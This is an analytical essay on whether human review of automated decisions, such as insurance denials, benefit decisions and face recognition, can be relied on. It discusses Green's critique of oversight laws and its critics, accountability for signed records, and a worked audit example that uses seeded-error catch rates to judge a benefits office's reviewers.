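US state laws on health insurance mostly regulate who may deny care. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) quotes the California rule at issue in the Cigna case, which allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to refuse to authorise care as medically unnecessary. Since 2025, California has also barred software from making that decision itself. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment.

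An auditor can quickly check a doctor's licence, but a licensed doctor can approve denials without reading them just as fast as anyone else. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment is more relevant to whether a review can be relied on, but it is much harder to verify.

### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that all of these rules depend on. Twenty of the documents restricted solely automated decisions, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

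Green first argues that the evidence is against all three approaches. People defer to wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the result worse. London police judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's output did not reliably help, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

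The argument's second, political part is that if people cannot catch a faulty system's errors, a rule requiring oversight makes the system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it may not change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it must be accurate enough to justify those changes, even when judges have discretion.

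The first argument is weaker for records than for predictions. A reviewer can't check whether a defendant will be arrested next year, and Green rightly says that judging such a forecast can be harder than making one. But comparing a note with a recording is easier than writing the note. Professional transcriptionists working from the recordings removed about nine in ten significant errors from dictated notes. However, most of the physicians in Biro's experiment missed any given planted error, so Green has good reason to treat oversight as ineffective until somebody shows otherwise.

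Green's proposed remedy is to make institutions justify the system before they use it. An agency would first publish a report explaining why software should have any part in the decision. Green would rule it out for some uses, such as face recognition by police. The report would also need evidence that people can oversee the software, from experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Green intends the process only for high-stakes uses. It would be excessive for a tool that drafts meeting minutes.

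### Replies from those who would repair oversight

Other researchers accept much of this evidence but draw a more hopeful conclusion. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's argument and proposes designing for oversight from the start instead of only auditing for its absence later. The obstacle it notes is that people prefer designs that let them see the machine's answer before deciding.

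*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software development, sets out conditions for reliable review that an auditor can test. Reviewers must be able to do the task unaided, have enough time and information, record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, and regularly encounter faults planted to test them. Each condition has an indicator, such as the share of planted faults caught or the share of decisions for which the reviewer recorded a judgment first. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers have neglected the overseer's job.

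*READY or Not* (2026) treats the success rate of human review as something to measure, or at least to state openly as an assumption, before deploying an AI agent. It cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That supports Green's pessimism about combining them. But a department needs to know whether reviewed drafts are better than unreviewed ones, and they can be, even if the best reviewer working alone would have done better still.

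Testing costs money, and regulators may accept weaker evidence. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast experiments that test whether overseers detect bad outputs with a checklist that asks whether someone has told them about automation bias. An employer could meet that checklist requirement by handing out a leaflet. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. They also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The simplest protection against this is to write down what would count as failure before collecting the results.

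Green and these critics agree that someone should test the reviewers, but disagree about what a good result would justify. Green argues that effective oversight could entrench a system that is unjust even when it works perfectly, because opponents would find it harder to object. This is a serious objection to police surveillance, but a weak one to a scribe that writes down what a patient said.

### Who answers for a bad record

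Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green uses the case to show how oversight shifts blame from the people who chose the system to those who operate it.

The social workers whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed took on full responsibility for their transcription tools, according to *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a comment by the law firm Browne Jacobson. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) adds that they did so without enough training or guidance.

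It is fair to hold reviewers responsible for a record they signed if they had time to check it, access to the source, training in the software's usual errors, and the power to reject a draft without penalty. If any of these was missing, the manager who set the workload or bought the tool should be responsible for at least part of the result. The vendor should be responsible for faults it knew about and did not disclose.

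Test results can help decide whether a reviewer is to blame for missing an error. If a department's reviewers miss half of the wrong income figures planted in their files, then missing a real one is poor evidence of carelessness, and disciplining the reviewer who missed it would not help the next claimant. A reviewer who approves 50 files without opening them is in a different position because the signature is false, as it was with the foreclosure robo-signers.

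It would be fairer to both sides if the system let reviewers sign a record as either "compared with the source" or "read only". Later readers would know how far to trust the record, and managers could no longer assume that every signature meant a full check. Managers might press staff to choose "compared with the source", so this works only alongside the other protections.

Hopkins also argues that if safe use depends on a few senior people with the experience to recognise a false reference, losing them or doubling their workload weakens the safeguard, even though the risk register still lists "human review".

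### One department's evidence file

Suppose an auditor visits a benefits office where software reads each application and drafts a decision with reasons. Eight reviewers check the drafts against the application files. Over six months they handle 12,000 drafts, the first 6,000 from version A of the software and the rest from version B. Before the period began, the office decided that at most 1% of its decisions should contain an error after review.

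| Item | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, from 400 unedited drafts | 2% (8 faulty) | 6% (24 faulty) |
| Catch rate, from 100 seeded errors | 80%, ± 8 points | 50%, ± 10 points |
| Drafts that reviewers rejected or corrected | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Estimated residual error rate | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Median review time | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Approvals in under 30 seconds | 450 | 450 |
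| Look-backs | 700 refusals re-read after a template fault, 31 overturned | None |
| Action on bad results | Template withdrawn within two days | Email asking for more care |

About 24 faulty decisions got through under version A and about 180 under version B. The half-year averages hide this difference, because reviewers caught 130 of 200 seeded errors across both versions, or 65%, which could be mistaken for a mediocre but stable review.

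The required catch rate depends on the software. If reviewers correct what they find, it is

required catch rate = 1 − (tolerated residual error rate ÷ error rate).

For version A this is 1 − (1% ÷ 2%) = 50%, and for version B it is 1 − (1% ÷ 6%), or about 83%. The auditor can pass a review if the whole margin of error lies above the requirement and fail it if the whole margin lies below. If the requirement falls inside the margin, the office needs to seed more errors before the auditor can decide.

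Version A passes because reviewers catch an estimated 72% to 88% of its errors and need to catch only 50%. Version B fails because they catch an estimated 40% to 60% and need to catch 83%. The error rates are also uncertain, but not enough to change either result. Version B's true error rate could be as low as 3.7%, but reviewers would still need to catch 73% of the errors.

### Which evidence is decisive

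The catch rate and the error rate are the strongest evidence of whether a review can be relied on, if someone outside the review team chose the seeded errors and scored the results. An office can fake a catch rate by planting obvious mistakes or warning the reviewers, so the auditor should ask to see the seeded errors and then take a fresh sample.

An auditor can draw 100 decisions at random and compare them with their files in about a day, at 4.5 minutes each. If version B's residual error rate really is 3%, a careful auditor has about an 80% chance of finding two or more faulty decisions. The chance is about 6% at version A's rate of 0.4%. The sample must also include any decisions that never reached a reviewer, because oversight depends partly on which outputs people see, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes.

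Nobody can check an application file in 30 seconds, so 900 approvals at that speed are strong evidence that those decisions had no real review. If two reviewers made nearly all of them, the auditor should ask what workload those two had. The healthy five-minute median proves very little, because time spent on a file doesn't show that the reviewer checked it carefully.

The rejection rate is easier to misread. It nearly doubled under version B even though reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors, and a manager could present the increase as greater vigilance. Reviewers can also raise the rate with trivial edits, such as changing a comma. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside such figures.

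A rejection rate of zero can be strong evidence that a reviewer is not checking the records. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion is too strong when the reviewer has seen only a few records, because careful reviewers also approve many records in a row when errors are rare.

Training certificates, written policies and signed assurances that staff "remain aware" of automation bias are the easiest evidence to produce. They matter mainly when they are missing, because an untrained reviewer fails most of the legal tests.

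The office's response to bad results is harder to fake, because a real response takes money or work and leaves evidence elsewhere. The look-back after the template fault led to 31 overturned refusals, and the auditor can confirm the payments in the accounts. The email about version B took almost no effort and probably didn't change anything. An office with a poor result and a prompt, expensive response may deserve more trust than one whose file contains only good results.

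Under the UK regulator's draft criteria, the 900 fastest approvals probably lacked meaningful human involvement. Most of the other decisions probably had it, even under version B, because people with authority considered the file before each one took effect. But a regulator applying a standard like Article 14's could still find version B's oversight ineffective, because reviewers missed half of the errors.

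### When the review fails

The office should first stop sending version B's refusals without a second check, because a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent. It also has to look back at the 6,000 decisions already made, starting with the refusals. It has four choices for new applications and can combine them.

Cutting the volume gives reviewers more time for each draft. Suppose they then catch 80% of errors again. With a 6% error rate, 1.2% of decisions would still be faulty, so the office would exceed its limit even with reviewers as good as they were before. Green's advice to fix the software is plainly right in this situation.

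Using the software for fewer kinds of cases works if the errors are concentrated in the kinds that are excluded. Suppose 240 of version B's 360 faulty drafts are among the 1,200 that concern self-employed applicants, out of 6,000 drafts in all. If staff decide those cases without the software, the error rate among the remaining drafts falls to 2.5% and the required catch rate to 60%. The present catch rate of 50% is probably still too low, but if reviewers also had more time and caught 80% of the errors, only 0.5% of those drafts would remain faulty. Staff would have to write the other 1,200 decisions themselves.

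The office could also add an automated check that recalculates each applicant's income from the file. If the check removes 70% of the faulty drafts before review, the error rate falls to 1.8% and the required catch rate to 44%. That is within version B's measured range of 40% to 60%, so the result would be inconclusive. The remaining errors may be harder to catch, and reviewers may review less carefully once they know about the check. The office would have to test the reviewers again with the check running.

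Stopping is the right choice if no plausible catch rate would be high enough, if the source material needed for checking no longer exists, or if an error would cause irreversible harm. Here, stopping could mean returning to version A, if the vendor still offers it. Otherwise staff would have to write every decision themselves, and the office should measure their error rate too, because tired, overloaded people also make mistakes.

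An office can stop using the software only if it still has people who know how to do the work. If it cut those jobs when it adopted the software, it may keep using a system that has failed its own test because it has no other way to pay claimants on time. The auditor should ask when the office last ran for a day without the software and how many decisions it completed that day.
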